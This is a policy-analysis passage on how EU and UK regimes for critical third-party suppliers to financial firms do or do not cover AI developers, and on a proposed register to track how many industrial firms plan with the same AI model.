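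European regulators designated 19 suppliers for oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A lead overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some cases. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable.

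The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. A cloud outage in October 2025 had drawn attention to the risk by affecting many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury's first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. In November it added five more, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, which supplies its investment management platform, Aladdin, to other financial institutions. The government expects the total to stay small, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

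No specialist AI developer is on the UK list either. Yet AI from outside suppliers is already in 53 percent of financial firms' most important AI systems, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Supervision also costs money, and the UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover it, according to *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026).

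Both regimes cover services to financial firms, not industrial planning, and both are about whether a service keeps running. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that oversight is limited to the resilience of those services. A model that answered every query on time but gave every bank the same wrong answer could still meet the resilience requirements. Checking whether customers could replace a supplier isn't enough either, because the replacement might make the same errors.

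The nearest British proposal outside finance is meant to protect national security rather than to keep errors independent. In August 2026 the government proposed amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers stop companies in energy, water, transport and health from using a particular technology supplier, whose name could stay secret (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). If ministers blocked one of only three or four vendors of planning models, the companies would have fewer to choose from and would be more alike than before.

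DORA's registers of contracts would be the most useful part to copy. Nobody knows how many steelmakers, utilities and chip plants plan with the same model. Companies could report their contracts to a regulator in confidence, as banks do, and the regulator could publish only the totals. The register would have to list each product's vendor and its base model, since two firms with different vendors may be using the same model.
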